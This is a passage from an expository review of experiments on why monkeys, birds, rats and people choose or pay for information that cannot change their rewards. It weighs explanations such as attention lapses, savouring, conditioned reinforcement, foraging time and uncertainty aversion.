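Knowing that a large drink was coming might have let a monkey tense its cheeks in readiness and enjoy the water more. To control for this, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a second version in which another shape, always informative, appeared for the last 1.5 seconds before every drink. This gave the monkeys time to prepare whichever colour they chose, so their choice only determined whether they learned the size of the drink at once or about two seconds later. They still preferred to know at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys gradually switched to the newly informative one,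 so they were not simply attached to a colour.

In later experiments, animals had to give something up to get the information. According to the University of Rochester, monkeys in a gambling task run by Blanchard, Hayden and colleagues accepted about 25 per cent less water to learn the result early. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports in *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* that mice also give something up for news of an upcoming drink.

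### Birds that give up most of their food

Birds give up far more food for advance news. In experiments by Thomas Zentall and his collaborators, pigeons chose between two options, both with a delay before any food arrived. One gave food 20 per cent of the time and signalled straight away whether it was coming. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time with no useful signal. The pigeons preferred the first option, although a bird that always chooses it gets 60 per cent less food than one that always chooses the second.

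Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, repeated the test with six starlings. Each bird pecked one of two white keys, which then changed colour for ten seconds. On the informative key, one colour was always followed by food and another never was. On the uninformative key, both colours were followed by food half the time. In the last three sessions, the starlings chose the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then lowered the chance of food on the informative key in steps, while leaving it at 50 per cent on the other.

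| Chance of food on the informative key | Choices of that key | Available food given up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 15% | Nearly all | 70% |
| 10% | Nearly all | 80% |
| 5% | About 75%, with large differences between birds | 67.5% |
| 0% | Very few | Little |

At 5 per cent, the average was no longer reliably above chance. The reversal at zero shows that the birds were not just pecking one side out of habit.

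The starlings also knew what the colours meant. When Vasconcelos and colleagues let them choose between the colours directly, the birds picked the sure-food colour over the uncertain ones in 83 to 89 per cent of trials, and the no-food colour over the uncertain ones in only 4 to 6 per cent. Yet at the first stage, when they chose between the keys that led to the colours, they still chose the key that usually led to the no-food colour.

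### How a learner comes to value a cue

To see why these choices are puzzling, it helps to know how a standard reinforcement learner assigns value to a signal. In temporal-difference learning, the learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each situation. Whenever it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way, it corrects the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

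The arrow means "becomes", and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when things turn out better than the learner predicted and negative when they turn out worse. (The full version also multiplies V(s′) by the discount factor γ, which hardly matters over a few seconds.)

If a large drink counts as 1, a tiny one counts as 0, and α is 0.1, the value of the cross rises from 0 to 0.1 the first time it precedes a large drink. The next time, the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. It eventually approaches 1. The coloured target that came before the cross then gains value too, because its update includes V(s′), the value of the cross. A target can therefore become attractive even though water never follows it directly.

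After long training, the values and errors settle at the following levels.

| | Informative target | Uninformative target |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error when the shape appears | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0 |
| Error when the drink arrives | 0 | +0.5 or −0.5 |

The two targets have the same value, so this learner has no reason to prefer either. The informative shape only makes the good or bad surprise come a couple of seconds earlier.

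Neuroscientists use the same equation to explain the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. These neurons fire in a burst when an event is better than predicted and go quiet when it is worse. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 neurons that they identified as probably dopaminergic. The neurons responded to the shapes and the drinks much as the table predicts, but their responses to the targets did not match it. On trials with only one target, the informative target excited the neurons and the uninformative one inhibited them, as if the informative target were worth more water.

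This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the animal chose the informative colour more often. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka concluded that the neurons respond to information as a reward. They suggested that information is rewarding because a learner can learn from reliable cues that arrive early. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and Ogasawara (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, later found that neurons in the lateral habenula, a small and evolutionarily old brain structure, combine the value of information with the value of other rewards. Activity in this structure influences what the animal chooses.

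The recordings show that the monkey's brain gives the informative target a higher value, which the monkey's choices had already suggested. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledged that their 2009 study could not identify the mechanism that produces this extra value.

### A lapse of attention that looks like curiosity

Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, reproduced both the monkeys' choices and the dopamine signals with a learner that assigns no value to information. They changed one assumption of ordinary temporal-difference learning. An animal has to keep track of where it is in a trial to connect a cue with a drink that comes two seconds later. Beierholm and Dayan assumed that it sometimes loses track, and does so more often when it expects less reward. They call this lapse disengagement. It is an automatic reaction to low expected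 reward and does not benefit the animal.

On a trial with a lapse, the drink still arrives, but learning proceeds as if the cue had led to a state worth nothing.

Take the simplified case with rewards of 1 and 0 at even odds. After the good-news cue, the learner expects 1 and stays attentive, so this cue is worth 1. After the bad-news cue, it expects nothing and may well lapse, but there is no reward to miss, so the cue is worth 0 either way. The informative option is therefore worth

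0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

After an uninformative cue, the learner's expectation is middling. Suppose that it loses track on one trial in ten. That option is then worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45

The learner prefers the informative option, although both give exactly the same water and nothing in its calculations refers to uncertainty or knowledge.

The result doesn't depend on perfect attention after good news. If the learner lapses on a fraction g of trials after the good-news cue and a fraction u after an uninformative one, the informative option is worth 0.5(1 − g) and the uninformative option 0.5(1 − u). The learner prefers the informative option whenever g is smaller than u. Lapses after bad news don't affect the comparison because there is no reward to miss.

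A gap of 0.05 may seem too small to explain a monkey that almost always chose the same colour. But the strength of a preference also depends on how consistently a learner acts on small differences. Beierholm and Dayan used a common rule in which the probability of choosing the informative option is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

where β measures consistency. With a difference of 0.05, a β of 28 gives 80 per cent and a β of 80 gives 98 per cent. They reproduced the difference between the two monkeys by changing β alone.

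The dopamine signals follow from the same numbers. In the monkey experiment, a third of trials offered only the informative target, a third only the uninformative one, and a third both. If the learner takes the informative target whenever it can, it gets that target on two thirds of trials, and its average expectation before a trial is about 0.483. A lone informative target, worth 0.5, exceeds that expectation by 0.017, while a lone uninformative target falls short by 0.033. The neurons' burst and dip would then be ordinary errors in predicting water, with the water slightly undervalued after an uninformative cue.

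Beierholm and Dayan also point to the monkeys' slow learning. The monkeys took between 1,200 and 2,400 free choices to acquire the preference, or to switch when the colours changed meaning. Beierholm and Dayan argue that information must therefore have been worth very little to the monkeys. This is only suggestive, because the monkeys may have needed a long time to work out which colour was informative.

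They also argue from the amount of uncertainty a signal resolves, which is 1 bit when food comes half the time but only 0.72 bits when it comes one time in five. An animal that wants to reduce uncertainty should therefore want the signal less when food is rarer, but pigeons in a 1999 experiment by Roper and Zentall wanted it more. The lapsing learner can show the same pattern if it compares values as ratios. Suppose it loses track on one trial in five when food is that rare, twice as often as in the original case. The informative option is then worth 0.2 and the other 0.16, an advantage of 25 per cent, compared with 11 per cent originally. However, the evidence from pigeons is mixed. The 2024 review by Ajuwon and colleagues cites a later study in which pigeons' preference for the signal grew with uncertainty.

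The model explains two monkeys' choices well when information doesn't reduce their reward, but it explains poorly why starlings give up most of their food for information. If a starling disengages on a fraction u of trials with the uninformative key, which gives a 50 per cent chance of food, that key is worth 0.5(1 − u). A bird that prefers an informative key with a 20 per cent chance must value the uninformative one at less than 0.2, so it would have to disengage on more than 60 per cent of its trials there. If it still prefers the informative key at 10 per cent, that figure rises to 80 per cent. Even a monkey that accepts a quarter less water for information would have to disengage on more than a quarter of uninformative trials. Beierholm and Dayan expected disengagement to have a modest effect, and they say their model can't explain pigeons that prefer a signalled 50 per cent chance of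 food to certain food.

It also predicts that dopamine responses to large drinks after uninformative cues fall into two groups, one about twice as strong as the other. If a monkey has lost track, a large drink is a complete surprise and produces a prediction error of 1 instead of 0.5. No one has yet been able to check this prediction properly, because these neurons fire so slowly that it is hard to tell two groups from one.

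### Good news, bad news and silence

An older explanation is that animals choose the informative option because its good-news cue has become a conditioned reinforcer. But the same option also produces a cue for no food, which should become as unpleasant as the good-news cue is rewarding. Temporal-difference learning treats the two cues symmetrically in this way, which is why it gave the informative and uninformative targets equal value.

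The explanation therefore works only if good news counts for more than bad. Relative to an uninformative cue worth 0.5, good news is a gain of 0.5 and bad news a loss of 0.5. If the loss counted half as much as the gain, the bad-news cue would be worth 0.25 and the informative option 0.625. An animal that ignored bad news entirely would treat the informative option as if it always led to food. That would explain why the starlings barely reacted as food on the informative key became rarer.

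Such an imbalance is plausible, because some theories of learning hold that animals learn more from events than from their absence. Researchers have looked for it by removing one of the cues. If animals want to resolve uncertainty, either cue should sustain their interest, since either resolves it. If they want the good-news cue, they should lose interest when it is removed. In several experiments from the 1970s onwards, pigeons did not keep choosing to observe when they could produce only the bad-news cue. Many psychologists took this as decisive evidence against the idea that animals seek information.

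Ajuwon and colleagues repeated the test on 24 rats, divided into three groups of eight. A rat pressed one of two levers and then waited ten seconds. Both levers led to food half the time, so the rats, like the 2009 monkeys, lost no food by choosing information. The uninformative lever always produced one of two sounds unrelated to whether food would come. In the first group, the informative lever produced a good-news sound before food and a bad-news sound before no food. In the second group, silence replaced the good-news sound. In the third, silence replaced the bad-news sound. The table gives the rats' choices in the last three of 14 daily sessions.

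| Sounds after the informative lever | Choices of that lever |
|---|---|
| Good news and bad news | 99.8% |
| Good news only | 98.8% |
| Bad news only | 90.0% |

The rats still developed the preference when either sound was removed. This contradicts the simplest form of conditioned reinforcement, in which an animal needs a distinct good-news cue. However, rats without the good-news sound took longer to develop the preference, which also counts against the idea that they care only about resolving uncertainty. If they did, removing either sound should have had the same effect, because both sounds resolve the same uncertainty.

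The researchers also timed how quickly the rats pressed the lever on trials with only one lever, which gave a slightly different result. By this measure, the preference was strongest when both sounds were present, and weaker but equal in the other two groups.

The rats could still receive good news in this experiment. In the group with only a bad-news sound, silence after pressing the informative lever meant that food was certain, and the rats understood this. During the ten-second wait, they spent 1.76 seconds with their heads in the food tray when silence meant food, compared with 0.70 seconds during the bad-news sound and 0.87 during the uninformative sounds. Silence could therefore have become a conditioned reinforcer. Animals generally find it harder to learn from the absence of a signal than from its presence, which would explain why this group was slower. Ajuwon and colleagues accept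 that they cannot rule this out, though they think a wish to reduce uncertainty probably plays some part.

No choice of sounds could fully solve this problem. If food is less likely after a sound, it must be more likely when the sound is absent. For example, if food comes on half of all trials and the bad-news sound plays on only half of the unrewarded ones, silence raises the chance of food from one half to two thirds. Silence is then still good news, though weaker. An experimenter can make the good news less noticeable but cannot offer bad news alone. Pigeons' failure to seek the bad-news signal may therefore show only that they learn little from its absence.

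Vasconcelos and colleagues trained five starlings on a task in which the 20 per cent key stayed dark when food was coming, instead of showing a signal. The birds at first preferred the 50 per cent key, but after a few sessions they switched, eventually choosing the 20 per cent key 97.7 per cent of the time, so they got less food as they learned more about the task.

### Savouring a reward in advance

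People often enjoy looking forward to a holiday, which economists call the utility of anticipation. In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) used this idea to build another account that assigns no value to information. In their model, a cue is worth the reward it predicts plus the pleasure of anticipating that reward, which they call savouring. Peter Dayan, who proposed the disengagement model with Beierholm, also worked on this one.

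Savouring alone does not make early news attractive. Suppose that looking forward to a sure reward of 1 adds 0.4 to its value. With the informative option, the animal gets good news half the time, so the average value is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. With the uninformative option, it looks forward to a half-chance of the reward throughout, which adds half as much, and the total is again 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Iigaya and colleagues therefore added the assumption that surprise intensifies anticipation. The weight on savouring is

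η = η₀ + c|δ|

where η₀ is its ordinary level, δ is the prediction error when the cue appears, and c sets the strength of the boost. Good news after an even chance brings an error of 0.5. If c is 0.4, the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the informative option is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The uninformative option stays at 0.7, because its cue surprises nobody. These figures assume that the animal feels nothing in particular about waiting for no reward. If it dreads that outcome, the model boosts dread in the same way.

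This account explains why the length of the wait matters. A longer wait leaves more time for savouring, so the preference for early news should grow, at least until the reward is so distant that it loses its appeal. In an earlier experiment by Marcia Spetch and colleagues, pigeons chose between certain food and a 50 per cent chance of food, where a signal after the choice revealed the outcome. They favoured the gamble more as the delay increased. Some pecked vigorously after learning that they had won the gamble but were comparatively calm while waiting for certain food. Iigaya and colleagues took this as a sign that surprise boosts anticipation.

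Iigaya and colleagues then tested the prediction on people. Fourteen heterosexual men chose between learning at once whether an erotic picture would appear and waiting to find out. Their choice did not affect the chance of a picture, which was 50 per cent. The men were indifferent when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds but preferred to know at once when it was 20 or 40 seconds. A second experiment with 31 men, which mixed the delays at random, had the same result at the two longest waits. The model fitted the first group's choices better than several simpler learning models did, but the researchers did not compare it with one that assigns value directly to resolving uncertainty.

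Early news should be more attractive before a long wait if animals enjoy anticipating a reward, but also if they dislike uncertainty. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that mice chose information more often when they had to wait longer for water, and mentions both explanations. The effect of delay counts against the view that animals value a given amount of information equally whenever it arrives, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

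Iigaya and colleagues also cite evidence against disengagement. In a follow-up by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, monkeys chose among targets that led to informative cues always, half the time or never. Neurons in the lateral habenula responded differently to the same informative cue depending on whether the target always led to one or did so only half the time. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka interpreted this difference as an error in predicting information. In the savouring model, it is an ordinary error in predicting reward, because the targets differ in how much boosted anticipation they lead to.

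If savouring is the right explanation, the animal uses the news to make the wait more enjoyable. The news is therefore still useful to the animal, even though the experimenter has made it useless for getting water. A monkey with this motive would have no interest in equally uncertain facts that gave it nothing to look forward to.

### A predator that can abandon the chase

Vasconcelos and colleagues treated the starlings' choices as a foraging problem. In the wild, a predator that learns its prey has escaped stops chasing and looks for something else, so bad news saves it time. A caged starling has to wait out the ten seconds after a no-food signal, but the way it values options may have evolved where such waits were rare.

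Foraging theory measures an option by food per unit of time. If p is the chance of catching the prey, s the time spent searching, t the length of the chase and h the time needed to eat, a predator that always completes the chase gets

p / (s + t + ph)

If it learns the result at once and abandons hopeless chases, it spends time t only when it is going to succeed, and gets

p / (s + pt + ph)

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that a bird choosing between two options also ignores the search time, since this is the same for both. Leaving out s reduces the second formula to 1/(t + h), which does not depend on p. With a ten-second wait and a negligible eating time, an informative option is worth one meal per ten seconds, however rarely it gives food. An uninformative option that gives food half the time is worth one meal per twenty seconds. The bird should therefore prefer the informative key even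 when it gives food only 20, 15 or 10 per cent of the time, as the starlings did. The formula does not explain why their preference weakened at 5 per cent.

The account also predicts that if birds don't count the time they spend waiting for food they know won't come, they should lose interest in news that comes too late to create any such time. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave six starlings the same signals at the end of the ten seconds instead of the beginning. These birds almost always chose the 50 per cent key, even though the other key still gave a signal that fully predicted the outcome, so the other starlings had been giving up food to get the news early. This fits the foraging account, but an animal that savours good news or dislikes prolonged uncertainty would also have little use for a signal that arrives with the food.

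It is less clear that the starlings' preference would serve them well in the wild. The argument holds only if the bird ignores search time as well as hopeless waits, but search time affects how much a real forager eats. In the experiment, 25 seconds passed between trials. If a bird could abandon the wait after bad news but still had to spend those 25 seconds before its next chance, the 20 per cent option would bring 0.2/(25 + 2) meals per second, or one every 135 seconds. The 50 per cent option would bring 0.5/(25 + 10), or one every 70 seconds. With these probabilities and a ten-second chase, the informative option is better only if the next prey turns up within about 3.3 seconds. Being able to act on bad news therefore improves the informative option, but not enough to make it the better choice in most environments.

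The foraging argument, as an account of why the preference evolved, is compatible with curiosity. Evolution could have given birds a taste for early news because such news usually saves time. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also propose a mechanism, in which the bird seeks only food and miscounts the time it takes to get it. The signal would then matter only because it determines which seconds are counted.

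### More than one motive

In their 2024 review, Ajuwon and colleagues consider the dispute open and point out that the explanations don't exclude one another. They find the best evidence for something like human curiosity in rhesus macaques, which want information more when they are more uncertain and prefer to have it earlier. The evidence is weaker for pigeons, even though pigeons give up the most for a signal, because they seem uninterested in signals of bad news and have not consistently wanted information more when uncertainty was greater.

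According to the review, physical preparation is unlikely to explain why animals give up food for information, since being ready for food can hardly make up for losing most of it. The review also finds that the original foraging model does not fit rats, which stop choosing information when doing so means losing too much food. Goldfish learned what the signals meant but showed no preference for them. Since goldfish also learn by conditioning, the experimenters suggested that conditioning may not be enough to produce the preference, and that some animals have evolved a separate drive to reduce uncertainty. The absence of an effect in one species of fish is weak evidence for these conclusions.

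A better way to separate the two motives is to vary the chance of reward. An animal that wants information should look for further cues mostly when the chance is near 50 per cent, where the outcome is most uncertain, and should be equally interested at 10 and 90 per cent. An animal that wants to see good-news cues should be much more interested at 90 per cent than at 10. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, two monkeys first saw a cue for the chance of reward and could then uncover a second cue by keeping their gaze on a mask. Looking had no effect on the reward, but how much they looked depended on both the chance of reward and the uncertainty. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, also found both motives in monkeys searching for reward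 cues, along with differences between individuals.

Nearly all these experiments use signals of food or water, so conditioned reinforcement or savouring could explain the results. The review recommends testing other kinds of information, such as how other individuals behave or what would have happened had the animal chosen differently. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, used no food. Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game in which two buttons made a puppet appear, and the puppet's location was more random for one button than the other. When the monkeys could see the difference, their choices shifted towards the button with a moderate amount of randomness. Food signals cannot explain this shift, but the monkeys were recreating uncertainty rather than resolving it, so the result fits an interest in moderately unpredictable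 events better than a desire to resolve uncertainty.

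## People who pay for information they cannot use

Experimenters can tell people in written instructions that a piece of information will change nothing, and then name a price for it. A starling has to learn by trial that a signal is useless and what it must give up to get it, and researchers have to guess how much the bird has understood.

In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, 227 people imagined being locked in a room for an hour, after which something might happen to them. They then answered questions such as whether they would pay $100 to know the result at once if they had a 90 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The payments were hypothetical, so participants could say yes without giving up any money. Other researchers have charged participants real money or, in one case, inflicted real pain.

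### A few cents for early news

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted the monkeys' choice for people. Their 40 participants each made about 110 choices in a lottery that paid 20 Australian cents or nothing, with equal chances. Before each result, the participant chose between two sets of five cards and watched the chosen set turn over, one card every three seconds. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss, while in the other set the colours were random. The result came after 18 seconds whichever set the participant chose, and the researchers told participants that it was already fixed.

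The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents. The researchers deducted this only from wins, so nobody could lose money on a round. At 5 cents, a participant who chose the informative set had an even chance of winning 15 cents instead of 20. This choice reduced winnings by 2.5 cents on average and could not increase them under any lottery result.

Across the four prices, participants chose the informative set on 43.95 per cent of trials. They chose it far more than half the time when the information was free, and less often as the price rose. Their choices cost them only 2.87 per cent of their available winnings, or about 27 cents for the average participant, who won $9.10 in an hour. Always choosing the informative set would have cost 11.25 per cent.

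At the three positive prices, the researchers tested whether people chose information more than 0 per cent of the time. This test is lenient because accidental key presses alone could push the figure above zero, and some participants reported pressing the wrong key. The statistical models are more convincing because they allowed for such errors. A model that included an intrinsic value for information fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than a model without one. It also fitted the group better when the researchers excluded the free trials.

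Bennett and colleagues also tried to keep people attentive during the random cards, since Beierholm and Dayan had shown that lapses of attention could look like a preference for information. On about a tenth of trials, one card showed a white X, and participants lost $1 if they did not press a key within 1.5 seconds. They responded about equally well with the informative and random cards. This rules out complete disengagement, though people may still have found the informative cards somewhat more engaging.

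In a second experiment, 40 new participants gave up a similar share of their winnings, 2.75 per cent. This time the cards turned over every one, three or five seconds, and people chose information slightly less often when it came more slowly. Iigaya and colleagues had found that people wanted early news more when the wait was longer. The two results need not conflict, because slower cards both lengthened the wait and delayed the news.

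### Pain for the result of a coin flip

A few cents may be too small a price to show how much people want information they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore had participants accept pain in exchange for information. A device briefly heated the participant's forearm to a temperature the participant had earlier rated as low, moderate or high pain. These temperatures averaged 38.3, 42.0 and 45.8 °C, respectively.

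On each of 96 trials, participants saw the two amounts they could win on a coin flip, such as 35 and 65 points, but not which amount each side of the coin was worth. If they accepted the heat, they learned this just before the coin landed, so they knew what they had won. If they refused, they waited just as long and saw the coin land, but did not find out the amount. The points went into their total either way, and the researchers made this clear at the start.

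The 40 participants accepted pain less often as it grew stronger, but they still accepted high pain in nearly half the trials. They accepted pain more often when the average prize was larger and when the two amounts were further apart. Accepting pain did not help them earn points, so a participant who cared only about points and comfort would have refused every time.

Participants in the card lottery were paying to know the result sooner, since everyone saw it within seconds. In the pain experiment, participants who refused the pain never learned the result of that flip.

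The experiment had no trials in which participants could accept the same heat to see an uninformative display. Some people who volunteer for a pain study might accept heat just because they are bored. But boredom would not explain why they accepted it more often when the amounts were 50 points apart than when they were 20 points apart.

### Relief from uncertainty or pleasure in a likely win

Bennett and colleagues suggest that people pay to escape uncertainty. Their model multiplies the value of each coming situation by

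e^(−kH)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about winning, in bits, and k measures how much the person dislikes it. (This k is a rate of discounting, not the price from the coin game.) Suppose for simplicity that the cards turn over all at once. With the random set, the chance of winning stays at one half, so H is 1. For someone with k = 0.1, the average win of 10 cents is then worth 10 × e^(−0.1), or about 9.05 cents. The informative set leaves no uncertainty and is worth (20 − c)/2 at price c. This person would therefore pay up to 1.9 cents for it, while someone with k = 0 would pay nothing. In the full model the penalty builds up card by card.

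Bode and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that their participants accepted a short burst of pain to escape the discomfort of not knowing. More anxious participants accepted low pain more often, whereas scores on a curiosity questionnaire were unrelated to acceptance. This is weak support, because the study had only 40 participants and found no link with anxiety at the higher pain levels.

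People might instead want news because they enjoy looking forward to a gain, a motive that Iigaya and colleagues called savouring. One experiment with 257 people separated this motive from the desire to reduce uncertainty. Participants received prizes from two lotteries at once and could choose one of the prizes to see in advance for free. One lottery had a wider range of possible prizes, and either could have the higher average. Participants who wanted to reduce uncertainty about their total winnings should choose the prize from the lottery with the wider range, whatever its average, while those who wanted a large gain to look forward to should choose the one from the lottery with the higher average.

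About half the participants responded to both the range and the average, 17 per cent only to the range, and 18 per cent only to the average. When the lotteries took money away, people tended to look at the smaller loss, which suggests that they were avoiding dread. Both motives are therefore present, in proportions that vary from person to person. In a companion task where information cost points, participants would pay only a little for it.

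Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023), in *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, also found a pattern that dislike of uncertainty alone does not explain. They gave 279 students a choice between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret", followed by a 20-second wait. The chance of winning ranged from 1 to 99 per cent, and the prize was adjusted so that the average win was always 500 points. Uncertainty about whether one has won is greatest at 50 per cent and equally small, about 0.08 bits, at 1 and 99 per cent. But the students' desire to find out grew as a win became more likely. When they stood to lose points, it generally weakened as the loss became more likely.

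### Good news that leaves some hope

Early news can also be partial, and people care which kind of partial news they get. In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond gave 700 people an even chance of winning $10. An experimenter rolled a die in front of the group and immediately covered it with a cup until the end of the session. Each participant chose between two kinds of clue, then waited about half an hour.

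One kind of clue could confirm a win. A computer showed winners a red ball half the time and a black ball otherwise, and always showed losers a black ball, so red meant a certain win, while black lowered the chance of having won from 50 to 33 per cent. With the opposite kind of clue, black meant a certain loss and red raised the chance of having won to 67 per cent.

Both clues remove about 0.31 bits of uncertainty on average, so someone who wanted only to reduce uncertainty would have no reason to prefer either. According to the online appendix to *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, about 79 per cent of people offered this choice took the clue that could confirm a win. Economists call such news positively skewed, because it has a small chance of being very good and a large chance of being mildly bad.

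People even seemed to prefer this clue to the full result. About 87 per cent of one group chose it over a clue that conveyed nothing, while only about 70 per cent of another group chose the full result over nothing. On average, people also put a higher price on positively skewed news than on full information. Someone who wanted as much knowledge as possible would prefer the full result, which removes one whole bit of uncertainty. Masatlioglu and colleagues connect the preference with hope, which a black ball reduces but does not eliminate.

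Across their five studies, between 11 and 30 per cent of people avoided the most informative signal even though it was free, so an experimenter would have to pay them to look at it. *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"* (Gauriot, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same results from the original data and confirms the conclusions with other statistical tests.

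### Buying confidence before a choice

In these experiments, participants had no decision to make after receiving the information. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, gave participants a decision, but the information could not change which choice was best. A computer put $20 in box A or box B, and participants won it if they chose the right box. The computer selected the box by picking one of two urns with equal probability and drawing a ball marked A or B from it. In one version, every ball in the first urn and 60 per cent of those in the second were marked A. Box A was therefore the better choice whichever urn the computer had used, but participants could pay to learn which urn it was.

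The table gives the share who agreed to pay in this version. Each row is a separate group of 21 to 23 people.

| When they could buy | Fee $0.50 | Fee $2 | Fee $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing a box | 78% | 43% | 35% |
| Before choosing, after naming their box for each urn | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| After choosing a box | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident at the moment they decide. Without the information, a participant chooses box A with an 80 per cent chance of being right. A participant who pays may be able to choose A with complete certainty, but may instead learn that the chance is only 60 per cent. One participant described the purchase as "a sense of security". After choosing, people knew no more about the urn than before, but only one in 21 would pay even 50 cents to learn about it.

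That last result seems to count against curiosity, since someone curious about the urn should also have wanted to know afterwards. However, participants received their payment straight after choosing, so they had hardly any time to be uncertain. In a follow-up, Eliaz and Schotter added a delay before the outcome, and more people paid, although the increase was significant only at the 13 per cent level. Confidence in a decision can't explain the card lottery, because Bennett and colleagues' participants had no box to choose and could not be right or wrong about the result.

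Eliaz and Schotter also ran a version with three urns, in which participants could ask about only one. Most buyers asked whether the computer had used the worst urn. Masatlioglu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as their participants preferred clues that could confirm good news. People may want to rule out the worst before they commit to a choice, but prefer to stay hopeful when they can only wait. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but they make it unlikely that a single fixed preference for information explains both results.

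### Did people believe that the information was useless?

All these interpretations depend on participants having understood and believed what the experimenter told them. They might have misunderstood the rules, suspected a trick, or thought that anything sold in an experiment must be useful.

The second row of Eliaz and Schotter's table shows a group used to test whether people buy the information because they fail to think ahead. Before the offer, these participants had to say which box they would choose if they learned which of the two urns the computer had used, answering once for each urn. All 11 who then agreed to pay 50 cents had named box A both times, so they had just stated that the answer would not change their choice. Demand was lower than in the first group, which suggests that failing to think ahead explains some of the buying, but the groups are too small to show how much.

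Other researchers have tested whether participants understood the rules or made the rules harder to doubt. Liew and colleagues set a three-question quiz, sent anyone who made a mistake back to the instructions, and excluded 22 people who failed more than three times. Masatlioglu and colleagues promised that the study involved no deception, and their participants could see that nobody touched the cup. In *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, card players could pay 5 pence to see what they would have turned over from the other deck. The researchers told them that the rounds were independent, so seeing that card could not help them later.

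Bennett and colleagues found no significant change in how often participants chose information across the seven blocks of their experiment. Someone who bought it to find out whether it helped should have stopped after a while.

In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), participants in a school-choice game could pay for information about a school even when they had no chance of admission, which made the information useless to them. Most offered nothing, but about 17 per cent were willing to pay. These people also tended to offer more for information when admission was possible, as one would expect if they valued knowing for its own sake in addition to the information's practical value.

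People who can repeat a rule in a quiz may still not fully act on it. Early news is often useful in everyday life, and people may have learned to overestimate its value. Lidayan and Acerbi (2025), in *Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering*, model people as estimating, with some error, how much reward a piece of information will bring. They tested this model in a task where some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to rewards. In preliminary results, it predicted people's behaviour better than models of intrinsic motivation did.

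Some of the information in that task was useful, so the result does not directly explain why people pay for information that is certain to be useless. Random errors alone wouldn't explain it either, because they would lead people to take free, useless information about half the time, and Bennett and colleagues' participants took it much more often. But consistently overestimating the information's usefulness could explain both the free and the paid choices. People who did this would be treating the information as a means to an end and would be wrong about how useful it was. Instructions can make this mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

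### Prices that people have to discover

Someone who knows that information is useless may still not know how much reward they give up to get it. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, point out that people in these experiments usually read the amount beforehand, whereas animals have to learn it from the rewards they receive. A bird may therefore not realise that it is giving up food for a signal.

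Embrey and colleagues let people discover the price of finding out. Participants made 60 choices between "Find Out Now" and "Keep It Secret", each followed by a 20-second wait. They knew that both options won half the time, but not that a win paid an average of 80 points after Find Out Now and 120 after Keep It Secret. Choosing to find out therefore cost an average of 20 points, or 2 cents, per trial.

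People who learn from experience sometimes choose the worse option anyway, so the researchers had a comparison group choose between a square and a triangle with the same payoffs but no early news. In the first experiment, with 99 people, the odds of choosing the worse option were 1.76 times as high when it came with news (p = 0.037). If people without news chose it 30 per cent of the time, that ratio would raise the figure to about 43 per cent. In a second experiment, with 253 people, the ratio was 1.46 (p = 0.005). People chose the worse option less often as they gained experience.

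People give up reward for news when they have to learn how much they are giving up, but their preference is much weaker than the starlings'. Unexpectedly, when Find Out Now was the higher-reward option, people chose it no more often than the comparison group chose its higher-reward shape. If news added a fixed amount to the value of any option, it should have made the higher-reward option more popular too.

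Embrey and colleagues also asked participants how many points each option gave. If early news had made people overestimate the points, they might have chosen Find Out Now because they thought it gave a lot of points, without meaning to give any up for information. The researchers found no consistent sign of this. But many of the estimates were wildly inaccurate, and the researchers had to discard those of 19 people in the first experiment, so it is uncertain how many participants knew they were giving up points.

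### One trait or several

Liew and colleagues gave their 279 students five questionnaires, which covered personality, curiosity, attitudes to information, intolerance of uncertainty and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The answers were almost unrelated to the students' choices in the task, which suggests that paying for useless information does not reflect a general appetite for knowledge. The choices were still consistent with each other, since students who wanted early news of gains also tended to want early news of losses (a correlation of 0.73). Liew and colleagues conclude that "information preference" is not a single trait.

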